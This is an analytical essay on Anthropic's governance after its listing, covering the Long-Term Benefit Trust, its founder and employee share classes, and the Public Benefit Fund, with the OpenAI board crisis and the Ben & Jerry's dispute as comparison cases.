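The bidder's best chance would be a deadlock among the founders over the election of directors. Class F would then follow the Class A vote, and the bidder would have about 90% of that vote, enough to fill the three general seats. Buying out founders one at a time would be less useful, because Class F would expire, not pass to the buyer, once fewer than three founders remained. In either case, the trust's four directors could still outvote the bidder's three.

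A friendly bid is more dangerous because the founders have a financial interest in the company, even though Class F itself carries no economic rights. A bid 50% above the listing price would be worth almost $10 billion more to each founder on their 240 million shares. If the founders decided to accept, only the trust's directors could stop the sale. As directors of a public benefit corporation, they could reject a high price because they thought the buyer would abandon the company's purpose. A trustee who gains nothing from the premium would be in a good position to support them. A majority of the founders could in turn block a merger that the trust's directors wanted.

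This protects a sharing commitment well against a buyer who wants to cancel it, but not against the people who already control the company.

### A joint decision to weaken the trust

The founders cannot remove the trust's powers with their general vote alone. The board must first propose any charter amendment, and the trust's four directors could refuse to do so. As the only holder of Class T, the trust could also defeat the amendment in a class vote.

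Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' part of that power comes from Class E shares, which Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, an amended filing from just before the listing, describes as having no economic rights and votes "only on certain limited matters." Popular AI calls those matters specified protections.

A power like this can override the trust's wishes only if using it requires neither board approval nor the trust's class vote. Delaware law allows that if the company writes the power in beforehand. A charter can make the rights of a class depend on outside facts, which could include a vote by other people, so it could set conditions under which Class T loses its powers. A trust agreement can also specify who may amend it. Either way, the trust would have accepted the condition when it took the share, and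 would not get a new vote when someone used the power.

Four of the seven founders, a majority, could be enough to decide the founders' side of such a decision. The share of employees needed would depend on the voting rule. If a simple majority of votes cast were enough and 60% of employees voted, just over 30% of all employees could carry the decision. If the rule required two-thirds of all employees, slightly more than a third could block it by not voting. The outcome would also depend on whether the trust received notice, whether the ballot was secret, and whether employees had time to hear the trustees' case.

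Suppose the trust had elected directors who wanted to give the Public Benefit Fund its next 2% of the shares after the company's value had risen by half. Issuing those shares would dilute everyone else by about 2%, so an employee whose stock had grown from $5 million to $7.5 million would lose about $150,000. A founder with 240 million shares would lose nearly $600 million if the rise were measured from the listing price, while the trustees would lose nothing. Class E and Class F carry no economic rights, but the people who vote them usually have a lot of money in the company through their other shares. Only the trust's share is voted by people who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

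If the founders and employees won, and the trust's seats went back to the general vote, the founders could elect the whole board. The new board could refuse to give the fund more shares, since further gifts are at its discretion, and a broken promise to give more might look like a delay. The fund would still own the shares it had already received, and the company's public benefit purpose would stay in the charter.

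Before the vote, the trust could replace any of its directors who supported the plan, and a board majority could dismiss the executives behind it. Dismissing them might lead employees to side with the founders. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the staff revolted and Altman returned within days. Employees are a useful second check if the founders lose interest in the mission and the staff do not, but a weak one if the disagreement is about money, or if they have more trust in a founder they know than in four trustees they have never met.

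There is a reasonable case for an override. The trustees choose their own successors, own nothing in the company and answer to no voters. Without an override, Anthropic would be stuck indefinitely with a trust that had been captured by a government, a rival or a group of friends. Founders and employees know the company well enough to notice such a capture. But the trust exists partly to restrain the founders, so a founder who is losing a dispute with the trustees has an obvious motive to conclude that the trust has been captured. Requiring agreement from a group with no financial interest, such as a court or the fund's eventual beneficiaries, would make the override safer but would also make real mistakes harder to fix.

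### How much power the trust has

Admirers of the structure see the division of roles as its main strength. *Neela Hummel on Anthropic* (How Is Incorruptible Going?, 2026) quotes Hummel, a financial planner, as most excited by the separation of "economics and stewardship," which companies usually combine. Investors can share in Anthropic's growth without choosing most of its directors. In the filing, Anthropic explains that it gives the co-founders a majority of the general vote because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission."

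Frazier called the arrangement one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also a gamble on the character of five people. Stokel-Walker adds that several parties would have to agree to change the structure, while it is unclear who has the final say on questions such as whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. The same uncertainty could affect a promise to share wealth, because the power to choose directors doesn't determine what those directors must decide.

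Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they keep Class F, and that the trust will take over once enough of them leave. This is plausible even though the trust elects more directors. The founders include the chief executive and the president, they control what information reaches the board, and employees know them. Part-time trustees who never set strategy would need a strong reason to overrule them. Still, the claim that the trust is powerless has become harder to defend since 2023, when it had not yet elected a majority of the board. It can now legally replace four directors without asking investors, and those four can dismiss the chief executive.

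The trust's record so far provides little evidence about whether it would. Its directors include Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Anthropic publicly welcomed its latest trustee. One would expect this kind of agreement whether the trust had chosen well or had avoided conflict. Better evidence would be an appointment that the founders had opposed, or a dispute over money in which the trust's directors outvoted them and kept their seats.

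## When controllers with no money at stake use their power

Anthropic's trustees have not yet had a public fight with the people who run the company. Two boards elsewhere, also with legal power and little money at stake, have had such fights, and both lost most of what they were fighting for. In 2021 an independent board at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's defied the company's owner, Unilever, and in November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive.

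### OpenAI in November 2023

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors and employees had claims on the subsidiary's profits, but the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had put in or promised about $13 billion and had no board seat. According to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents, Microsoft had an effective veto over mergers, payouts to investors and changes to the company's structure, but this did not stop the board from dismissing Altman.

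Four of the six directors made that decision. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders with no equity in OpenAI. The fourth, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had a financial stake, which he put at about $7 billion when he testified in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. They dismissed Altman at noon the next day, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Murati had called Microsoft's leaders 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat and quit within hours, and the head of research resigned that day.

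By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and his team. OpenAI employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter telling the board they might leave unless every director resigned. They said Microsoft had promised "positions for all OpenAI employees," according to 6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit*. Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of the 770 employees joined the threat.

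The board gave in on Tuesday night, four days after dismissing Altman, and he returned as chief executive. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

The employees had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their equity at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal threatened that sale. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* put key employees' holdings at $10 million or more each. Microsoft estimated that hiring the staff and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion, or roughly $32 million per employee. An employee might therefore lose very little by following Altman but end up with worthless equity by staying, and the nonprofit could not have made a competing offer.

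The staff probably had motives besides money. Many of them trusted Altman, and the board had told them almost nothing. Sutskever testified that he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, and that he had not been worried about his equity.

### What the court records added

Much of this detail comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. In video testimony reported by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Toner said the directors acted on a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight." According to Fortune (2023), she had said in 2023 that the decision was about trust, not AI safety, although Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of it. Toner's account matters more for a sharing commitment, because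 a board can't enforce any promise if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

The directors knew little about the company they controlled. GeekWire found that Toner and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. The case against Altman rested partly on a 52-page memo by Sutskever. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check several of the claims with the other people involved. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Looking back, he called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

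The board also failed to win the support it needed. Nadella testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors and called the episode "amateur city," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but was the first to sign the staff letter, Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

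When executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is defensible for a nonprofit that wants AI to be safe, since closing a dangerous company might be the right thing to do. A trustee protecting a promise to share wealth can't take that position, because a collapsed company would have no wealth to share.

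Microsoft then had a say in who replaced the directors, although one of its executives described its formal position at OpenAI as "zero voting rights." Altman sent possible names to Nadella, who objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board was free to ignore them, according to GeekWire's trial coverage. One person Nadella suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined the board the following year.

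The nonprofit kept all its votes and legal powers throughout, and its successor, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the for-profit company. But the membership of the nonprofit's board changed, and people with money at stake helped choose the new members. A charter that perfectly protected the nonprofit's votes would not have prevented that.

### Ben & Jerry's

When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave some power with an independent board. The merger agreement gave the independent directors authority over the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, and they chose their own successors. Unilever also agreed to fund a charity, the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

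According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board resolved their disagreements in private for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license, because it no longer wanted its ice cream sold in the occupied West Bank. Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and some customers began boycotts. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli rights to the manufacturer's owner, Avi Zinger. The board sued to block the deal (Fortune 2022) but settled later that year, and the ice cream stayed on sale.

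Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the directors hurt the investors and also got the opposite of what they wanted, since Zinger can now sell the ice cream permanently. They add that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was ever worth. The dispute probably explains only part of that loss, because Unilever's failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business also upset its shareholders in early 2022.

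In a second lawsuit, which began in 2024, the board accused Unilever of censoring its statements about Gaza, suppressing planned criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied the censorship and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. In a new version of the complaint in May 2026, the directors alleged a "coordinated effort" to take away their powers, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

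In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept 19.9% of it. A new nine-year limit on directors' terms, applied retroactively, removed three Ben & Jerry's directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reports that six of the eight board members had gone by late January 2026, and that the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever. Magnum says the directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026).

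Term limits are sensible for directors who choose their own successors, and Mittal had served since 2008. But a limit that counts past service and benefits the company the directors are suing is also an easy way to remove them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less exposed to this risk because a class vote protects its right to elect directors.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation joined the lawsuit in March 2026. It had asked to join after its funding under the 2000 agreement stopped (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). On August 21, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Stempel reports in *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* that the merger agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even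 over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

The two claims that survived in full concern money. Unilever allegedly owed $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers under the 2022 settlement, and the judge said the directors could sue over those payments on their own behalf. Their broad authority over a "social mission" gave them much weaker grounds to sue than the two fixed sums did. The foundation's funding also seems to have continued for about 25 years, including several years of open conflict. Drafters of a sharing commitment could reasonably conclude that an agreed payment is easier to defend than a general power to protect the company's values.

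### What the two boards lacked

A controller without money depends on people who have it. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. This dependence affected the company well before the crisis. Murati testified that the goal staff mentioned most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, which Altman had told them they needed to secure Microsoft's next investment. The nonprofit's directors could have objected, but they had nowhere else to get several billion dollars.

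The nonprofit's directors also had almost no staff of their own. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. The directors had to rely on people who worked for Altman, and those people had good reason to be careful about what they said and to whom. A trustee watching for diversion would have the same difficulty, since the finance department that could spot an overpriced contract reports to the executives who signed it.

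Going to court requires the right to sue and enough money to pay for the case. Almost two years into the second Ben & Jerry's lawsuit, the judge was still deciding who could bring which claims. A multinational can treat the legal fees as a minor expense, but independent directors or a small charity could spend more on a dispute over $4.5 million than they would win.

A controller with no money at stake loses little by doing nothing. OpenAI's directors could have kept Altman, and their seats, without losing any money. But Toner said that after they acted against him, a company lawyer told her she would be in breach of her legal duties unless she resigned immediately. At Ben & Jerry's, Mittal claims in a defamation suit that Unilever threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct if she did not leave. Unilever and Magnum have asked the court to dismiss the suit.

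Legal liability may push trustees further toward inaction. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company but presumably would not sue trustees who are too lax. They would also be unlikely to sue a trustee who let the company cancel a gift.

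Some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. A company could pay several years of a trustee's legal and research costs in advance into an account that the managers can't touch. It could also give the trustee direct access to the accounts and an express right to sue over missed payments. Replacing Microsoft's computers or winning over 700 employees would be much harder.

### Bribes and threats

OpenAI's outside directors had what is, in theory, the main advantage of a disinterested controller. A controlling owner with 2% of an $80 billion company would have had $1.6 billion at risk and a strong reason to keep Altman, whatever they thought of his honesty. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had no equity to lose, so they could act on their doubts. The Ben & Jerry's directors lost no money when they gave up sales in the West Bank, because Unilever bore the loss. With no money at stake, neither board would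 have lost any on a large gift or made any by selling the company.

But a threat can work on people who don't respond to money. OpenAI's employees had nothing to offer the directors, so they threatened the organization the directors were trying to protect. This kind of threat works better the more a trustee cares about a sharing commitment. Suppose a company has promised the public $10 billion, and its employees say they will leave unless the trustee agrees to cut the gift to $5 billion. If a walkout would destroy the company and *q* is the chance that a refusal leads to one, refusing gives the recipients an expected (1 − *q*) × $10 billion, and agreeing gives them $5 billion. A trustee who thinks only of the recipients should agree whenever *q* is more than one half. A trustee who didn't care about the recipients could refuse more easily, but would have no reason to protect the gift.

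The employees' threat was unusually credible in 2023 because they could have lost everything by staying, and Microsoft had offered to cover the cost of leaving. A sharing commitment would normally cost them far less. Few people would quit a job they like over a gift that diluted their shares by 2%, though a gift of half the company's profits might provoke a revolt. Employees who joined after the company made the promise would also have less reason to complain, because they accepted their equity knowing part of the profits would go elsewhere.

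### Amoral drift

Some legal scholars think profit pressure wears down structures like these, whoever has the votes. Hart and Zingales called the process "amoral drift," and in their version it works through takeovers. Shareholders with tiny stakes don't feel responsible for the outcome of a bid, so they sell to a buyer who will raise profits by dropping the company's principles, even if they would rather the company kept them. Boards that want to avoid such a bid drop the principles first. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

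Within weeks of Altman's return, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). He accepted that good corporate governance could help for a while, but argued that it could not be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks" (quoted in Board Agenda, *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance*, 2023).

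"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" extends the argument to companies that no outsider can buy. AI developers need scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Young companies can't pay for all of that in cash, so they pay partly in equity. Employees and suppliers paid this way want higher profits, as shareholders do, but unlike ordinary shareholders they can also cripple the company by leaving. The article calls them "superstakeholders" and suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have been "solving for the wrong variable" when they took power away from shareholders.

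This explains the events at OpenAI better than the takeover story does, since nobody there needed to buy a vote. It also describes a real danger to sharing commitments, because employees with equity pay part of the cost of every gift. But the article calls its account of the crisis speculative, and the equity may have mattered less than it assumes. Employees with ordinary salaries might also have revolted if a board had dismissed a popular chief executive without explaining why.

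### Replies to the argument

The OpenAI crisis was a poor test of what a well-run board could do. The directors had no lasting successor ready, gave OpenAI's largest investor a few minutes' notice and acted just before a share sale that would have made many employees rich. A board that had investigated properly, published its reasons and waited for the sale to close might have kept more of the staff. But its main weakness would have remained, because a wealthy rival could still have offered the staff jobs.

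Failures also attract more attention than successes. If a manager drops a plan because a trustee would object, the public may never hear of it. Ben & Jerry's and Unilever settled their disputes privately for about 20 years. The directors may have won many of them, but outsiders can't tell, which is a reason not to credit the directors with undocumented wins.

Foundation-owned companies, which are common in several European countries, offer broader evidence. "Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" cites research that found them fairly profitable and able to keep to a foundation's mission. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers but think of themselves as the company's owners. These companies show that a mission can survive for a long time under commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence about trustees with no economic rights, because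 a foundation that owns a company usually receives its dividends and can use them to pay for staff and lawyers.

Fried and Reiter accept the drift argument's point that guardians of a company's mission may do too little, but they say guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to investors or share investors' losses. They propose a kill switch like the one Anthropic gave its investors. They expect the threat of dismissal to make Anthropic's trustees more careful than the boards of OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's were. The founder share has since weakened that threat.

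A kill switch would make trustees less likely to wreck the company, which would also help anyone waiting for a share of its wealth. However, it would give the final say to people who save money when the company cancels a gift. Fried and Reiter are mainly concerned with investors' losses, and they base their argument on only two failures. Their argument is strongest against trustees with broad power over strategy and weaker against a trustee whose only job is to ensure the company makes its agreed payments.

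"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" suggests changing the incentives of employees and suppliers instead. A company could give employees more shares if it meets its safety goals, though safety is hard to measure and some harms take decades to appear. This method would work better for a sharing commitment, because anyone can check whether a payment arrived on time. The article also discusses low-interest bonds that turn into shares if the company abandons its mission. Suppose a company had sold bonds that would become 10% of its stock if it canceled a gift worth 2%. An employee with $10 million of stock would gain about $200,000 from the cancellation and lose about $1 million from the conversion, before counting the debt that the company would no longer owe. That employee would have a financial reason to side with the trustee. Finding enough investors who will accept a low return would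 be difficult, because a single AI developer may need tens of billions of dollars.

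## Economic rights without votes

Owners of nonvoting shares gain and lose with the company but have no say in who runs it, which is the opposite of a trustee's position with no money at stake. If a company shares its wealth by setting aside nonvoting stock, as Anthropic has done through its Public Benefit Fund, people other than the beneficiaries decide how much the stock earns and when it pays anything.

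### Equal treatment in the charter

The basic protection for nonvoting shareholders is a promise that they will receive the same money per share as other shareholders. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the rights of Class A and Class N shares as identical except for voting and conversion. If the board pays a dividend of $1 on each Class A share, it must also pay $1 on each Class N share.

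Charters often extend equal treatment to a sale of the company. Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* entitles holders of its one-vote shares to at least as much in a merger as holders of the founders' ten-vote shares, in the same form of payment. Without a clause like this, a buyer could pay the founders extra for their votes. The clause covers only payment for the shares, so a buyer could still offer a founder a lucrative job.

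Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote, but they generally convert to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so the seller need not accept a lower price for the missing vote. Anthropic announced that seven technology companies bought Class N shares alongside the November listing at $83 each, the same price the public paid for Class A. Votes were worth little to these companies anyway, because the founders' Class F share outvotes all the Class A shares combined. Nonvoting stock also suits large firms that invest in a competitor, because American antitrust law generally lets companies buy it without reporting the purchase in advance.

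### The class vote after Fox and Snap

The class vote covers charter amendments that would adversely change a class's powers, preferences or special rights. In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court interpreted those words narrowly in a case about the broadcaster Fox and Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

Two years earlier, Delaware had begun to let companies shield senior officers from some damages claims for carelessness, as it already did for directors. Fox and Snap added the shield to their charters with only their voting shareholders' approval. Nonvoting shareholders sued, arguing that the right to sue careless officers for damages was one of the powers of their stock. The court followed a 1942 precedent and held that the class vote protects only rights that the charter gives to a particular class. The right to sue comes with shares in general, so the nonvoting shareholders had no vote on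 losing part of it.

Under this ruling, Anthropic would probably need Class N's approval to halve the class's dividend or remove its right to convert. It probably would not need approval to drop its public benefit purpose, because the change would affect every class the same way. A public fund might care more about the purpose than the conversion right, but only the conversion right is specific to its shares.

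The fund would also have little influence within its own class. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google owns 13.4%, according to Zinner. If all of that is Class N, the two companies would together have about six times as many Class N shares as the fund, and could approve a change that benefited them at the fund's expense.

### Suing a controller after SB 21

Nonvoting shareholders can still sue if a controller diverts money from the company. Such suits used to be risky for controllers in Delaware, because they usually had to prove that any deal between themselves and the company was fair. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a controller could fully escape this burden only if both an independent committee and a majority of the unaffiliated shareholders' votes had approved the deal.

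In March 2025, after several companies had left the state or threatened to, Delaware amended its corporate law through a bill known as SB 21. Approval by either independent directors or shareholders unaffiliated with the controller is now enough for most deals between a company and its controller, and only a deal that takes the company private still needs both. The amendments also made it harder to challenge the independence of a listed company's directors and freed controllers from paying damages for carelessness. A shareholder of Clearway Energy, which had bought a project from its controller, argued that the law unconstitutionally limited the power of Delaware's business court to judge fairness. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in early 2026.

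Under SB 21, anyone who holds a majority of the votes in general board elections is a controller, and so is anyone who can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore seems to have two controllers, the founders' company and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Suppose Anthropic overpaid the founders' company by $2 billion for one of its other businesses. The Public Benefit Fund's shares would lose about $90 million in value. Under the old rules, the founders would probably have had to defend the price in court unless both a committee of directors and a shareholder vote had approved the deal. Now a committee of at least two disinterested directors could protect the deal by approving it in good faith and with the relevant facts. A shareholder vote could protect it instead, but only votes cast would count, which appears to leave out Class N. Class N holders therefore depend on the trust to choose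 directors who would reject such a deal.

Deals with suppliers face less scrutiny because the suppliers don't control the company. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. If the prices in those contracts were 1% too high, shareholders would lose $9 billion before tax, and the fund's part would be about $400 million. For each extra dollar Amazon charged, it would lose about 15 cents through its Anthropic shares and keep 85. Anthropic's managers would have to agree to the price, but nonvoting shareholders can't replace managers who bargain badly.

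### Dividends and sales

Courts seldom order a company to pay a dividend unless the board has acted in bad faith. In the best-known exception, Michigan's highest court ordered Ford Motor Company in 1919 to pay its shareholders about $19 million after the Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the company, complained that Henry Ford was holding back its profits. He had said he wanted to spread the benefits of the business to workers and customers, which helped the brothers' case. Directors of a public benefit corporation can openly give that kind of reason, so a similar suit against Anthropic would be harder to win.

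Nonvoting shareholders normally can't vote on a merger either, but they may have appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set the fair value of their shares and order the company to pay it in cash. Delaware denies these rights in some mergers to holders of listed stock, who can sell on the market. That exception would not normally apply to an unlisted class with few holders, such as Class N. Appraisal can correct a low price, but it doesn't compensate anyone for gifts the buyer cancels.

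The directors could refuse a sale for that reason. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He argues that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused such a high offer because they distrusted Musk, and that public benefit charters are meant to avoid this situation. But the choice still belongs to the directors. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

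### The fund's shares

Anthropic has transferred 846,840,960 Class N shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price, to the Public Benefit Fund, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese report on the final prospectus.

The transfer equaled 5% of the company's fully diluted shares on June 30, a count that includes options and convertible debt as if they were already stock. Anthropic then sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the listing and the private sale to the technology companies, which reduced the fund's stake to around 4.6%. The stake did not lose value, because the company received about $117 billion for the new shares. If Anthropic gives shares away or sells them for less than they are worth, the fund's stake would fall in value as well as percentage.

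The fund can give its shares to others or sell them, publicly or privately, to pay for its work. Its holding is three-quarters the size of the whole November public offering, so it would probably have to sell over several years to avoid pushing down the price. If it sold everything to independent buyers, the shares would become Class A and carry only about 3% of the general vote, so the fund's lack of votes matters less than who controls the fund.

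### Do the 50% steps compound?

When Anthropic announced in October that each 50% rise in its value could bring the fund another 2% of the shares, the wording left open whether the steps were fixed, each equal to half of the starting value, or compounding. The final prospectus settled on compounding. The first threshold is 50% above the $83 offer price, and each later threshold is 50% above the one before it. The price at step *n* is therefore

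*P* = $83 × 1.5ⁿ.

The first three thresholds are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. If the share price rose tenfold to $830, it would pass five thresholds, and the board could add five grants of 2% each. With fixed steps of $41.50, the same rise would pass 18 thresholds and allow grants totaling 36%.

The table assumes that the fund keeps all its shares, that the board makes every grant in full with new stock, and that Anthropic issues no other shares. It starts from about 18.4 billion fully diluted shares.

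| Steps passed | Share price | Fund's largest possible stake | Value of that stake | Value if the board adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $83.00 | 4.6% | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| 1 | $124.50 | 6.5% | $151 billion | $105 billion |
| 2 | $186.75 | 8.3% | $297 billion | $158 billion |
| 3 | $280.13 | 10.1% | $552 billion | $237 billion |
| 5 | $630.28 | 13.6% | $1.74 trillion | $534 billion |

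Each grant increases the fund's stake by slightly less than two percentage points, because the new shares also dilute the fund's existing ones. But later grants are worth far more because the share price has risen. After five steps, more than two-thirds of the fund's possible wealth would come from grants that the board could have chosen not to make. If AI makes Anthropic extraordinarily valuable, which is when sharing would matter most, the public's share will depend mainly on what the board chooses to do.

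The board can make a grant only after a sustained rise in the share price. The stock must close above the threshold on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, which takes more than four months, and its average close over the ten trading days before the grant must also be above the threshold. If the board delayed and the price fell back, it could lose the chance to make the grant. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so they would need to rise another 40% to reach the first threshold.

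The test depends on the share price, although the October announcement referred to the company's value. If Anthropic issued enough new shares to double the total and the price stayed the same, its value would double but it would pass no threshold.

Anthropic compared the steps with pay packages that give technology executives more stock as their companies grow. An executive who meets the targets usually has a contract and can sue for the shares. The fund has no such right, because the board decides on each grant separately.

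### Who directs the fund

Anthropic set up the fund as a limited liability company that it wholly owns, rather than as a tax-exempt charity, so that the fund could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic has said that the fund will not use its Anthropic stock for lobbying or political donations.

Wealth that a company transfers to its own subsidiary remains within the group. If Anthropic paid a $10 billion dividend, about $460 million would go to the fund, but Anthropic would still own the fund. Other shareholders give up nothing until the fund passes money or stock to someone outside the group. The transfer therefore protects the public less than a gift to an independent charity would.

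Until Anthropic's board approves rules for governing the fund, the board decides what the fund distributes. The decisions will then pass to four initial managers: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their fellow founder Jack Clark, and Shah, the trust's chair. If they decide by majority vote, the three founders can outvote Shah. Shah's employer, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the sort of nonprofit that might seek a grant, so the rules should specify when a manager must step aside from a decision.

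Outsiders appear to have no claim on the fund's shares until the fund gives them away. Anthropic had named no recipients and set no payment schedule by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). A worker who lost a job to AI could not demand a payment, and a charity could sue only if the fund had made a binding promise to it. LLCs also disclose less than charitable foundations. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf warned that payments outside conventional charity could make the fund's public benefit harder to assess.

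American tax law would have required a private foundation to publish an annual return, avoid most dealings with insiders and pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year, or about $3.5 billion on assets of $70 billion. A foundation also can't return its assets to the donor. An LLC can spend money in ways that would be difficult for a foundation, including payments to people who are not poor, but its owner keeps more power over it.

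As the sole owner, Anthropic could normally change the LLC's rules, replace its managers, or dissolve it and take back the shares. The fund's governing agreement could prevent this by requiring someone else's consent, and Anthropic has said it will publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months. For now, a board vote to cancel the fund would need a majority of four out of seven, including at least one director elected by the trust. Cancellation would also embarrass a company that had just described the fund to investors. Both make cancellation harder, but neither gives the intended recipients a right to the stock.

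A buyer of Anthropic would acquire the fund along with the rest of the business. Merger agreements often cancel stock that the target's subsidiaries hold, so the buyer might not have to pay for the fund's shares. The fund has a legal right to object as a shareholder, but its managers would have to use that right against the company that owns it.

### Amazon, Google and Intel

Amazon and Google also hold Class N shares, but their contracts give them other kinds of influence. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the two companies' funding depends partly on milestones, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner found no evidence that suppliers had used their contracts to pressure Anthropic. But a company has a reason to listen to a supplier whose chips and money it needs, regardless of the supplier's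 voting rights.

Broadcom, which bought about $1 billion of Class N stock in November, has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. The notes would carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. They would give Broadcom a fixed claim on Anthropic, which the Public Benefit Fund doesn't have.

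A contract can also limit a shareholder's influence, as with the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already awarded but not paid, in return for 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. The shares carried ordinary votes, but the government took no board seat or special information rights and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

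A passive stake that always votes with the board can entrench managers more than nonvoting stock does. If the stake carries 10% of the votes, opponents need almost 56% of the rest to win. If it were nonvoting, the other shareholders alone would decide the result. A government may not need the votes because it has other ways to influence a company, but a public fund lacks those alternatives.

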